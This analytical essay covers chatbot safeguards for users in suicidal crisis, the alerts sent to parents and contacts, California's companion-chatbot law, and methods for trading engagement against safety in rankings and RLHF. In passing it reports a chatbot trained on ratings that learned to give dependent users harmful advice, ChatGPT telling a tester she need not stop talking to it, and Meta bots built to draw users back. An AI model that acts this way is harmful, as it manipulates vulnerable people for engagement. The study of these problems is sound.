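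In its August 2025 post, OpenAI described two weaknesses. Its classifiers sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were, so they let through content they should have blocked. Its safeguards also worked less reliably in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke its own rules. The second weakness matters because people who rely heavily on a chatbot are likely to have long conversations with it.

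OpenAI then began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model, which it said followed safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). By October, the company reported that an updated GPT-5 gave the desired response in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a separate set of long, difficult conversations.

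OpenAI chose the test conversations because models were likely to fail on them, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower. But the company also wrote the standard, built the tests and used automated graders to score the answers. As a partial check, clinicians compared answers to 630 difficult prompts and found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o.

These tests mostly measure how well ChatGPT answers in conversations that somebody has already identified as dangerous, rather than how many dangerous conversations it fails to recognise. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (November 2025), a study by Common Sense Media with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm lab, examined recognition. It found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had all improved on explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions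 that affect young people. It rated the overall risk unacceptable.

Signs of danger can also be spread over several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs, written by a specially trained model. ChatGPT uses them only when there is a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, separate from the memory used for personalisation. In suicide and self-harm scenarios, the summaries improved safe responses by 39% across several conversations, and related training improved them by 50% within long single conversations. These percentages are hard to interpret without a starting point, since a 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

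OpenAI also checked whether the summaries made ordinary conversations worse. Users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without them, which suggests that a product can get better at recognising people in crisis without becoming less appealing to other users.

### Alerts to parents and friends

Since September 2025, parents who link their account to their teenager's have been able to receive an alert when ChatGPT detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an extension of these alerts to adults, who can name one friend, relative or carer as their contact. The contact must accept the invitation within a week.

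If automated monitoring then detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained reviewers examines the case and decides whether to send a notification, which OpenAI tries to do within an hour. The message says that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in with the user, but it doesn't include a transcript.

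An hour may be too long in an emergency, but few users may have set up Trusted Contact at all. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had never told its reporter, her editor or several other users about the feature. A colleague who opened a new account received no prompt to set it up. When she asked for it in voice mode, where it doesn't work, the chatbot first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said adoption was "good" but gave no numbers. It also said that ChatGPT may suggest the feature to someone who is already typing about suicide. That user would still have to choose a contact and wait for the contact to accept.

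Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT's parental alerts by sending the chatbot more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched its version for teenagers in August 2026. On more than a dozen newly linked accounts, testers posing as teenagers talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and no parent received an alert. Some of these conversations lasted an hour, according to *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* by Fowler (2026), who works at the Institute. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) covers one part of the testing, while Fowler counts four alerts in all. All four involved accounts that already had weeks of conversations about sensitive topics.

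OpenAI replied that the tests did not reflect how the protections work. Alerts can take several hours to start after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended before then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none produced a timely alert, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. OpenAI's explanation would account for some of the missing alerts, but a delay of several hours is also a gap in protection that parents would want to know about.

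The Youth AI Safety Institute infers that alerts depend on an account's history, not on how serious a message is. If so, one reason may be that flags are more often correct in a group where acute risk is more common. Suppose 5% of teenagers with weeks of sensitive conversations are at acute risk. If a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others, 83% of its flags would be correct, compared with 12% in the general population. Waiting for a history therefore spares many families a false alarm, but it also means that a teenager who says for the first time that she wants to die triggers no alert, however plainly she says it.

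The Institute also found that, after the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the testers thought necessary. Among prompts that clinical reviewers had marked as needing a crisis resource, the share of answers naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. But Fowler adds that ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult.

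Part of the apparent decline could be chance. A fall from 33% to 23% would be surprising if 400 prompts in each round called for a hotline, but not if only 100 did. A before-and-after comparison also reflects anything else OpenAI changed in those weeks. Neither objection explains the low rate itself, which is more worrying than the fall.

### What a good response does to usage

Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that people who intend to kill themselves need to be connected to a human trained in assessing suicide risk. If a chatbot persuades a user to seek that help, the user leaves the app, which looks the same in the usage data as leaving because the answer was annoying.

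Crisis detection would reduce use only slightly. Suppose each of a million users has five sessions a week, and every flag leads to one lost session. The first detector in the table would lose 11,335 sessions out of five million, or 0.23%, and the better one would lose 0.05%. With the first detector, 88% of the lost sessions would come from false alarms, so a better detector serves both engagement and user safety.

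However, a team that judged a detector by usage alone would go beyond removing false alarms and raise the threshold until the detector flagged nobody, because that would also add sessions. The measure would include the sessions gained by not flagging the 1,350 people the detector could have helped, but not the help they missed.

Break reminders involve a milder form of the same trade-off. 凤凰网 reports OpenAI's figure that nearly half of teenagers paused or left within five minutes of seeing one. The figure shows that OpenAI is willing to use a feature that can end a session. The company also presents it as a sign that the reminders work, but many of those conversations would have ended within five minutes anyway. To measure the effect, OpenAI would need to withhold the reminder from a random group of teenagers who were due to see it.

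Companies also build features that encourage more use, which can conflict with user safety. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites leaked documents that describe Meta training chatbots to message users first to "improve re-engagement and user retention". Such a message might comfort a lonely person or draw her back into a conversation she had managed to leave. ChatGPT's wording alone can create pressure to keep talking. When one of the Institute's testers wrote that her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Fowler gives this as an example of the emotional dependence that the teenage version was supposed to discourage. OpenAI did not necessarily train for that reply, which could be read more kindly as an attempt to avoid making her feel rejected.

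### When caution drives people away

A chatbot can also be too cautious. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, her best friend and her therapist didn't know she was suicidal. She had told only ChatGPT, in a conversation of nearly 1,800 pages. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, told NPR that many people feel they would burden others with their struggles, and that a chatbot is free, always available and nonjudgmental.

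If a chatbot answered every dark thought with a hotline number, or if users believed it would report them, some might stop telling it anything or move to another product. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that teenagers may turn to chatbots with fewer safeguards, often without their parents' knowledge.

Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, draws the opposite lesson from her daughter's death. She believes ChatGPT kept her daughter from opening up to other people. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line, but nobody knows whether Rottenberg called. A person might confide only in a chatbot partly because doing so relieves the need to tell anyone else. One case can't show how often this happens, or whether Rottenberg would have confided in somebody without ChatGPT.

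Whether alerts help on balance depends on how many people they deter from confiding. Suppose that 1,000 people confide suicidal thoughts to a chatbot with no alerts, and 100 of them go on to reach someone who can help. If alerts raised that rate from 10% to 30%, they would do more good than harm unless they deterred at least two-thirds of people from confiding. If they raised it only to 15%, deterring a third would cancel the benefit. A company would have to measure both effects to know whether its alerts help.

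Clinicians see reasons why people in crisis might accept having a contact notified, and reasons why they might stop disclosing suicidal thoughts. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention charity, held focus groups with people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or survived attempts. They wanted to be able to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, expects more reluctance from people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. She told NPR that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe others would be better off without them. Letting users choose the contact, and telling users before notifying anyone, probably reduces the number who fall silent, but it leaves out everyone who doesn't enrol.

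OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged that experts remain unsure how best to handle these crises, as Giacomazzo reports in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*. Reiley rejected that answer and urged the company to give researchers access to the conversations of users who have died. This could help clinicians write better labels, but it would also expose things those users had told nobody else.

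Monitoring can also reduce living users' privacy. OpenAI says on a help page that trained reviewers may read conversations its monitoring flags. With a detector like the first one in the table, seven out of eight people whose conversations reviewers read would not be at risk. OpenAI doesn't show parents their teenagers' conversations by default, and in August 2025 it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because such conversations are so private. It could report threats to other people if a reviewer saw an imminent danger. A record of who has been suicidal would also be valuable to anyone selling advertisements or trying to increase use, so users have reason to ask who else in the company can see it.

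### California's rules for companion chatbots

In October 2025, California's governor signed a law affecting these decisions, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). The law covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it may well include general-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT.

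An operator may let such a chatbot talk to users only if the operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The operator must publish the protocol's details on its website and use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation. The law sets no limit on missed cases or false alarms.

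From July 2027 operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That number will be hard to interpret. If every flag led to one referral, an operator using the first detector in the table would report 11,335 referrals per million users, or 1,899 at the stricter setting, even though the same people were in danger. A low count could mean that few users were in crisis or that the operator missed most of them. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required regular independent third-party audits. Auditors could have looked for missed cases, but the enacted law doesn't require audits.

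The legislature also dropped a clause aimed at engagement. Another California Legislature analysis describes an earlier version of the bill that targeted chatbots that give rewards at unpredictable intervals or encourage people to use them more. The final law regulates how companion chatbots respond to a crisis but leaves operators free to maximise use the rest of the time.

People who suffer an injury because an operator broke the law can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This gives operators a reason to refer too many people, since a missing referral may lead to a lawsuit and the law has no penalty for an unnecessary referral. Giving out a hotline number too often is probably better than giving it too rarely, as long as the chatbot continues the conversation afterwards.

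During continuing conversations, operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. Few teenagers will see the reminder if it appears only every three hours. According to OpenAI's figures in 凤凰网, fewer than 2% of teenage users stay on ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch.

The word "knows" may limit the protection further, because a court may have to decide whether a company knows what a user has told its chatbot. The Institute's testers spent a week sending about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults, with hints of a younger user such as middle-school homework and the start of puberty. OpenAI's age-estimation software never moved the accounts to the teenage version. The testers then said repeatedly that they were 13. Fowler reports that ChatGPT replied with a remark about how people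 develop "at 13" while the accounts remained classified as adult.

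## Putting both goals into one formula

Once a company has an engagement prediction and a risk estimate for the same post or reply, it needs a rule for combining them. It can take a weighted sum of the two, maximise one while setting a limit on the other, or give one strict priority over the other.

### A weighted sum, a constraint and strict priority

Suppose a company has built five versions of a chatbot. It measures engagement, E, on a scale where the current version scores 100, and safety, S, as the percentage of test conversations with people in crisis that a version handles well. The numbers are invented.

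| Version | Engagement (E) | Safety (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (current) | 100 | 40 |
| 2 | 75 | 65 |
| 3 | 60 | 90 |
| 4 | 20 | 91 |
| 5 | 50 | 60 |

The company can drop version 5 because versions 2 and 3 beat it on both measures. The other four form the Pareto front, the set of options where improving one measure always worsens the other. The front shows which trade-offs are available, but the company still has to choose among them.

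With a **weighted sum**, it picks the version with the highest value of

E + w × S

where w is the number of points of engagement it would give up for one point of safety. If w is 0.5, version 1 wins with a score of 120. If w is 1, version 3 wins with 150.

With a **constraint**, it solves

maximise E, subject to S ≥ s

where s is the lowest safety score it will accept. If s is 60, it releases version 2, and if s is 80, version 3.

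With **strict priority**, also called lexicographic order, it picks the version with the highest S and uses E only to break ties. It therefore releases version 4, giving up 40 points of engagement compared with version 3 to gain one point of safety, which could easily be noise in the test. If it first rounded safety scores to the nearest ten, versions 3 and 4 would tie on safety and version 3 would win on engagement.

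A constraint can also protect engagement at the expense of safety. If the company requires E to stay above 95 and then maximises S, it keeps version 1. Facebook made a similar choice after it tested demoting posts that users thought were bad for the world. It approved the weaker version, which did not reduce sessions.

### Trade-offs that a weight cannot reach

No value of w selects version 2, because it beats version 1 only if w is above 1 and beats version 3 only if w is below 0.6. On a graph of engagement against safety, version 2 lies below the straight line that joins versions 1 and 3, in a dent in the Pareto front. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) points out that no linear weighting will favour a solution in such a dent.

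A team that raises w gradually from zero will therefore see no change until w reaches 0.8. The winner then jumps from version 1 to version 3, and engagement drops by 40 points. The team might conclude that no compromise exists, even though version 2 is one. A single formula that penalises a version only for falling short of a required safety level, such as E − 2 × max(0, 65 − S), would select version 2. Version 2 then scores 75, version 3 scores 60 and version 1 scores 50.

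The company could also give version 1 to half its users and version 3 to the rest. Average engagement would be 80 and average safety 65, so engagement would be higher than with version 2 and safety the same. But half of the people in crisis would get a chatbot that handles only 40% of their conversations well.

Such mixtures matter for the mathematical link between constraints and weights. To maximise engagement while keeping average safety at 65 or more, a company can maximise

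E + λ × (S − 65)

where λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. For any fixed λ, subtracting 65 doesn't affect which version wins, so this is a weighted sum with w = λ. The right value here is 0.8, because along the line between versions 1 and 3 each extra point of safety costs 0.8 points of engagement. The multiplier is thus the price of making the requirement slightly stricter.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) explains why finding λ once and then using it as a permanent weight can fail. When λ is 0.8, version 1, version 3 and every mixture of them score 80, so a system that maximises the score could choose version 1 for everyone and miss the safety requirement by 25 points.

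The remedy is to keep adjusting λ, raising it while the system violates the constraint and lowering it otherwise. Szepesvári shows in a small simulation that λ has to adjust faster than the system it controls. If it adjusts more slowly, the system swings between the extremes, which here would be versions 1 and 3. He adds that nearly all the papers he knew that used two speeds had adjusted λ at the slower one. He also doubts that companies could defend a permanent mixture, because it is hard to hold anyone accountable when chance decides what a customer sees.

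A weighted sum can give safety strict priority over engagement if safety is scored in discrete steps. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a paper on training search agents, uses this method for two other goals. It scores the final answer from 0 to 1 and adds a bonus of at most 0.25 for progress in finding documents, so a fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one. Similarly, if a company scored each reply 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, and added at most 0.25 for engagement, no unsafe reply could outrank a safe one. But if safety scores can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, no weight on safety is large enough to guarantee that the safer reply always ranks higher. Vamplew and colleagues note that a single number cannot, in general, represent this kind of strict priority, called lexicographic order.

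### The dispute over a single reward

Researchers have also argued about whether a single number, called a scalar reward in reinforcement learning, is enough to guide an intelligent system. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that maximising one reward in a rich environment could produce most or all of the abilities associated with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still needs to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead its rivals. Silver and colleagues write that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that people can supply it through clicks or thumbs-up ratings. They regard learning with several objectives as a special case of maximising a single reward.

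Vamplew and colleagues reverse this last point, because a single reward is just a list of rewards with one entry. They also give practical reasons to keep the list. If a company's priorities change, a system that has learned about each objective separately can adapt almost at once, while one trained only on the total has little information to help it adapt. When something goes wrong, a system with separate objectives can show what it traded away, while a single-reward system can report only that its action maximised the reward. They propose that a system learn the best policies for many different priorities. An overseer would then choose one, review the results at regular inspections and after incidents, and switch if necessary.

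The two papers partly answer different questions. Silver and colleagues say in a footnote that their hypothesis is about the abilities that arise from pursuing a goal, and that whether rewards can represent every goal is a separate matter. The distinction matters for user safety. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated ratings learned to recognise dependent users, as Silver and colleagues might expect, and then gave them harmful advice. Training it to use that ability to protect people would have required a different reward.

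*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves that a single reward can express someone's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns consistency over time. Constraints on averages can break two of the standard axioms, independence and continuity.

Independence means that if you prefer one option to another, you should still prefer it after mixing both with the same third option. A constraint can violate this, as the five versions show. A company that requires average safety of at least 65 prefers version 2 to version 1, because version 1 fails the requirement. Now suppose half the users will get version 3, and the company has to choose a version for the other half. With version 2, average safety is 77.5 and engagement is 67.5. With version 1, average safety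 is exactly 65 and engagement is 80. Both mixtures meet the requirement, so the company now prefers version 1. No single reward averaged over users can produce this reversal, because the version with the higher reward also gives the mixture a higher average reward.

This shows that constraints can express goals that a scalar reward cannot, but it also counts against using an average constraint for user safety. Version 1 is no safer than before. The company can accept it only because other users are safer than the rule requires, and that extra safety does not protect the people talking to version 1. A separate limit for each user would not allow this.

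Continuity requires that if you prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to you as B. Giving safety strict priority violates continuity, because no other gain could make up for even the slightest additional risk. A company that held this view could not release a chatbot if withholding it were even marginally safer. Most people accept some risk from a useful product, so a single reward might express their goals in principle. Finding the right reward is harder, and Vamplew and colleagues doubt that the people who specify rewards will get them right on the first attempt.

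### RankAid

A recent proposal for recommender systems puts engagement and crisis protection into one short formula. Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, describe RankAid, a re-ranking method. A first model predicts how likely a user is to interact with each item, and RankAid then calculates

score = max(0, relevance − α × v × risk + β × v × benefit)

Relevance is the first model's prediction. The user's vulnerability, v, is 0 for someone who is stable and 1 for someone in an extreme crisis. Risk is how harmful the item could be, and benefit is its potential to comfort or calm. All four range from 0 to 1. The weights α and β set the strength of the penalty and the bonus, and an administrator can adjust them independently.

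When v is 0, both adjustments are zero and the user sees the ordinary ranking. As v rises, harmful items move down and comforting ones move up. RankAid is therefore a weighted sum whose weights depend on the user. This is an advantage over a fixed penalty, which would protect a few users by hiding a bleak film from everyone.

Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues tested the formula on MovieLens 1M, a standard collection of film ratings. They had a language model play a clinical psychologist and rate the risk and benefit of 3,882 films from their titles, genres and plot summaries. It labelled 18% of the films harmful and 48% therapeutic. It gave *Toy Story* a risk of 0.05 and a benefit of 0.85, and the thriller *Copycat* a risk of 0.70 and a benefit of 0.30. The researchers set α and β to 0.2, raised v step by step from 0 to 1, and recorded each user's top ten recommendations.

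| Vulnerability (v) | Harmful films in the top ten | Therapeutic films in the top ten | Ranking accuracy (NDCG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 53.2% | 0.220 |
| 0.56 | 0% | 93.8% | 0.162 |
| 1 | 0% | 97.0% | 0.150 |

NDCG, or normalised discounted cumulative gain, measures how close a list comes to the ideal order, in which the films a user rated highest come first. A perfect list scores 1. Accuracy fell by 32% between v = 0 and v = 1, which Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues call "slight". A platform would probably disagree, since changes of half a percent in use have mattered to Facebook and YouTube. But NDCG measures agreement with people's ratings, not how much they use a product, so the loss of engagement could be larger or smaller. A list that departs from a user's usual taste may also be what she needs in a crisis.

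Most of the loss in accuracy had occurred by v = 0.56, when accuracy was down 26% and the harmful films were already gone. Raising v to 1 lowered accuracy further and added only about three percentage points of therapeutic films. An administrator who cared mainly about removing harm could therefore reduce β and perhaps recover some accuracy.

No real users took part in the simulation, so it can't show whether the new lists would have calmed anyone. The language model's labels also determined both which films RankAid demoted and which films counted as harmful in the results. If the model had rated a dangerous film as comforting, RankAid would have promoted it to people in crisis, and this would have counted as a success in the table.

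The simulation also changed users' vulnerability but not their tastes. If a person in crisis watches more bleak films, the first model will predict high relevance for the films that RankAid needs to demote.

### When the harmful item still wins

High relevance can outweigh the penalty. Suppose a user is in an extreme crisis, so v is 1, and the system is ranking two items. Item A has a relevance of 0.9, a risk of 0.8 and a benefit of 0.1. Item B has a relevance of 0.6, a risk of 0.1 and a benefit of 0.7. With both weights at 0.2, as in the simulation:

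A: 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.76

B: 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.72

The harmful item still comes first. The table shows what happens if the company doubles α and keeps β at 0.2.

| α | v | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.72 | A |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 | A |

Doubling α puts the safer item, B, first, but only if the system has an accurate estimate of the user's vulnerability, v. If v is set to 0.5, A ranks first again. B ranks first only when v is above 0.75.

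This is consistent with the simulation, in which harmful films disappeared at the lower weight. Going by the average labels, the formula at v = 1 lowers a harmful film's score by about 0.12 and raises a therapeutic film's by about 0.10, so the harmful film stays ahead only if its lead in relevance was more than 0.22. Item A exceeds that, with a lead of 0.3. Among thousands of films, most users probably have enough therapeutic ones within 0.22 of the top, but someone whose history is mostly bleak material may not.

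By contrast, a cap that removes every item with a risk above 0.5 would remove item A regardless of its relevance or the weights. But it would also remove *Copycat* for everyone who enjoys thrillers. The company could instead apply the cap only to vulnerable users, for example by removing items when v × risk is above 0.5. The cap would then remove A at v = 1 but keep it at v = 0.5, where v × risk is 0.4.

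### The second model inside the formula

Both RankAid and a personalised cap need a value for v, which neither produces. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues assume that "external methods", such as language analysis, will supply it. The apparently single objective therefore depends on a separate crisis detector, which somebody has to build with its own labels and measure of success. If the detector misses a person in crisis and outputs a v of 0, the formula gives her the ordinary engagement ranking. The risk and benefit scores come from another model.

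A company can't avoid this by training everything to increase engagement, because α and β would then drift towards 0, and so would v for everyone, as happens with any detector judged by usage alone. The formula can combine the two goals during ranking only because somebody has set its safety terms by a standard other than engagement.

*SafeCRS* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines a cap with a weighted sum in a chatbot that recommends films and games. In one example, someone with a severe phobia of firearms asks for a film for an eight-year-old girl, with a plot about a woman fighting monsters. *Resident Evil* matches the plot but is a poor choice for this person. This system also depends on a second model, a language model that infers such sensitivities from the conversation.

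For films, Hao and colleagues calculate the risk for each sensitivity as

risk = max(graded severity, trigger)

Graded severity runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a parents' guide. The trigger is 1 if a film contains something specific that the user needs to avoid, such as self-harm, and 0 otherwise. A trigger of 1 sets the risk to its maximum, however mild the rest of the film is. The system treats a film as unsafe if its risk is at least 0.66.

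They first trained the chatbot on example lists with unsafe items removed, then used reinforcement learning with separate rewards for relevance, safety and list length. Before adding the rewards together, they put them on a common scale by subtracting each reward's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise, a reward that usually varies by 0.5 would have ten times as much influence as one that varies by 0.05, even with equal weights. Here, correct recommendations were rare and safety penalties were common, so safety could have outweighed relevance.

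GPT-5.2, which had no special safety training for this task, violated the user's needs in 35.1% of its top five film recommendations. The best-performing SafeCRS model reduced this to 1.2%, but its top ten included fewer of the films that people had actually recommended in the original conversations, 11.1% compared with 13.8% for GPT-5.2. A few violations remained because training turned the absolute veto in the labels into a penalty. A company that wanted to exclude every film it had labelled unsafe would still have to check the finished list and remove any that remained.

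SafeCRS training cut the small model's violations from 21.8% to 1.2% and raised its share of matching films from 6.8% to 11.1%. Hao and colleagues conclude that safety and relevance are not inherently at odds. A system that starts well below the Pareto front can improve on both, but the trade-off may return once it gets close. The labels were also imperfect. People who checked 50 test cases judged that the films kept as suitable respected the user's constraint only 74% of the time.

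### Separate models for reward and cost

Chatbot developers face the same choice between weights and constraints when they train a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF usually relies on a single reward model trained on people's overall preferences. A refusal can be harmless but unhelpful, so a person giving one overall verdict must decide privately how much each quality counts. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates helpfulness and harmlessness from the start.

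Dai and colleagues instead asked crowdworkers to compare answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The workers also marked each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. The cost is above zero for answers the model classifies as harmful and below zero for the rest. Separating the questions made the judgements more consistent. Workers agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

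The goal was to maximise the average reward while keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero. Standard reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues required it only of the average:

maximise average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

The constant d makes the limit stricter or looser. They enforced it with an adjusting Lagrange multiplier.

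"Safe RLHF" started with Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot, and trained it in three rounds. Between rounds, the researchers searched for questions that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training set. On the test questions, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original.

The researchers also tried weighted sums, maximising reward − ν × cost with seven fixed values of ν from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. The middle values of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjusting multiplier. This is some of the most direct evidence that a constraint can work better than a fixed weight in practice, though it comes from one small model, with GPT-4 as the judge.

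The experiment balances harmlessness against helpfulness, not engagement. A company could use the same method with a reward model that predicts return visits, but the two goals might conflict more, because the most helpful response to someone in crisis may be one that ends the conversation. Dai and colleagues also trained only on single exchanges, so their cost model could not learn from danger that builds over weeks.

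A limit on average cost works poorly for rare crises. Suppose 1,500 conversations in a million involve a person in danger, and the chatbot answers all of them badly, at a cost of 10 each. If every other conversation has a cost of −1, the average is −0.98, well below the limit of zero. The bad answers would need an average cost above 665 to break the limit. A developer can reduce this problem by training on a larger share of crisis conversations than occurs in ordinary use, as Dai and colleagues did with harmful questions. But the limit then applies to the training mix, so meeting it doesn't guarantee a particular level of safety for real users.

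Later methods change how strict the limit is and when it applies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee that the trained model will satisfy its constraint, and aims to provide one that holds with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty. SafeDPO (2025) solves the constrained problem with supervised learning. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, which is better suited to rare crises because many harmless answers can less easily offset a few terrible ones.

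Another method goes back to a single ranking. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) describes BFPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers. For each pair, the target for how strongly the model should favour the more helpful answer is proportional to

1.5 × (more helpful answer is safe) − 0.5 × (less helpful answer is safe) − α

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false, and α is a constant unrelated to RankAid's. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.5 if both answers are safe and 1 if only the more helpful one is. If only the less helpful answer is safe, the target is −1, so the model learns to prefer it. If neither is safe, the target is −0.5, and the model learns to prefer the less helpful of two harmful answers. One number can therefore put safety first here, because an answer is simply safe or unsafe. Somebody still has to supply the safety labels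 separately from the judgements of helpfulness.

In the first round, the Safe RLHF cost model correctly classified 96% of test answers as safe or unsafe, but its accuracy fell to about 85% in the next two rounds, which included harder questions. A constraint on predicted cost can't protect users from harm that the cost model fails to detect.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the chatbot writes each answer, without retraining it. This might let a company set a stricter limit for a user whom a detector has flagged, much as RankAid increases its penalty with v, without making the chatbot more cautious with everyone else.

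## Safety measures inside a system that keeps learning from engagement

A formula such as RankAid's adjusts a model's predictions, and the platform then trains the model on how users react to the adjusted feed. A safety measure therefore changes both what people see and what the model learns. The learned changes can remain after the measure is removed, or they can work against it.

### The sleep reminders

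In the spring of 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to get its users to go to bed earlier. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, each under about thirty seconds, telling viewers in a friendly tone that it was late and time to sleep. The company wanted to show that it cared about users' well-being and to learn how a small change in ranking affects both users and the recommender. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed the results in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

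The platform has more than 400 million daily users. A typical user's feed contains about 400 videos a day, and she spends about 1.8 hours on the app. Like X, the platform ranks videos by a weighted sum of predicted actions.

The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. Whenever one of them opened the feed between 1 and 5 a.m., the system added a small constant to the scores of the reminder videos. A reminder appeared only if this boost lifted it above enough competing videos, and once a user had received one, the system stopped boosting reminders for that user. The other 90% kept the ordinary ranking, which occasionally showed them a reminder too.

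Luo and colleagues sampled 100,000 users from each group. About 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. During the campaign, the treatment group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. A separate week-by-week analysis, which gives slightly different figures for the campaign itself, followed both groups for two months:

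| Difference from control group | Campaign week | First week after | Fourth week after | Eighth week after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +13.8% | +6.9% | +5.0% | +3.6% |
| Total use | +2.1% | +0.9% | +0.9% | Not significant |
| Live-stream viewing | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

The late-night effect is clear in every week, but the effect on total use after the campaign is only marginally significant in some weeks. Treated users who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the experiment used it no more than similar control users, which is the expected result if the boost worked as designed.

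These figures are averages over the whole treatment group, most of whom never saw a reminder. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among people who saw one because of the boost. But that percentage is relative to the average user's late-night use, and about a third of users were never on the app at that hour. People scrolling at 3 a.m. watch more than average, so the increase was probably smaller relative to their own habits.

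### Why a bedtime message might keep people up

Luo and colleagues think the platform had been showing some users less celebrity content than they would have liked. The recommender could not easily correct this, because it learns from reactions to what it shows and rarely showed those users any celebrities. The campaign did show them celebrities. If a user watched a singer tell her to go to sleep, the recommender would record only that she had watched a singer, and could then offer her more entertainment of that kind long after the boost had ended. Luo and colleagues call this "forced exploration".

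Their model shows why the recommender might not have found this out without the campaign. Let θ be the share of celebrity content that would suit a user best, m the platform's estimate of it, and s the share it actually shows her. The feed's fit to the user is

fit = 1 − (θ − s)²

and she watches more when the fit is better. The platform normally sets s equal to m. New data move its estimate by ω(θ − m), where ω lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the data are more informative. Because changing the recommendations has costs, the platform ignores small corrections and updates only if

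ω × |θ − m| > Δ

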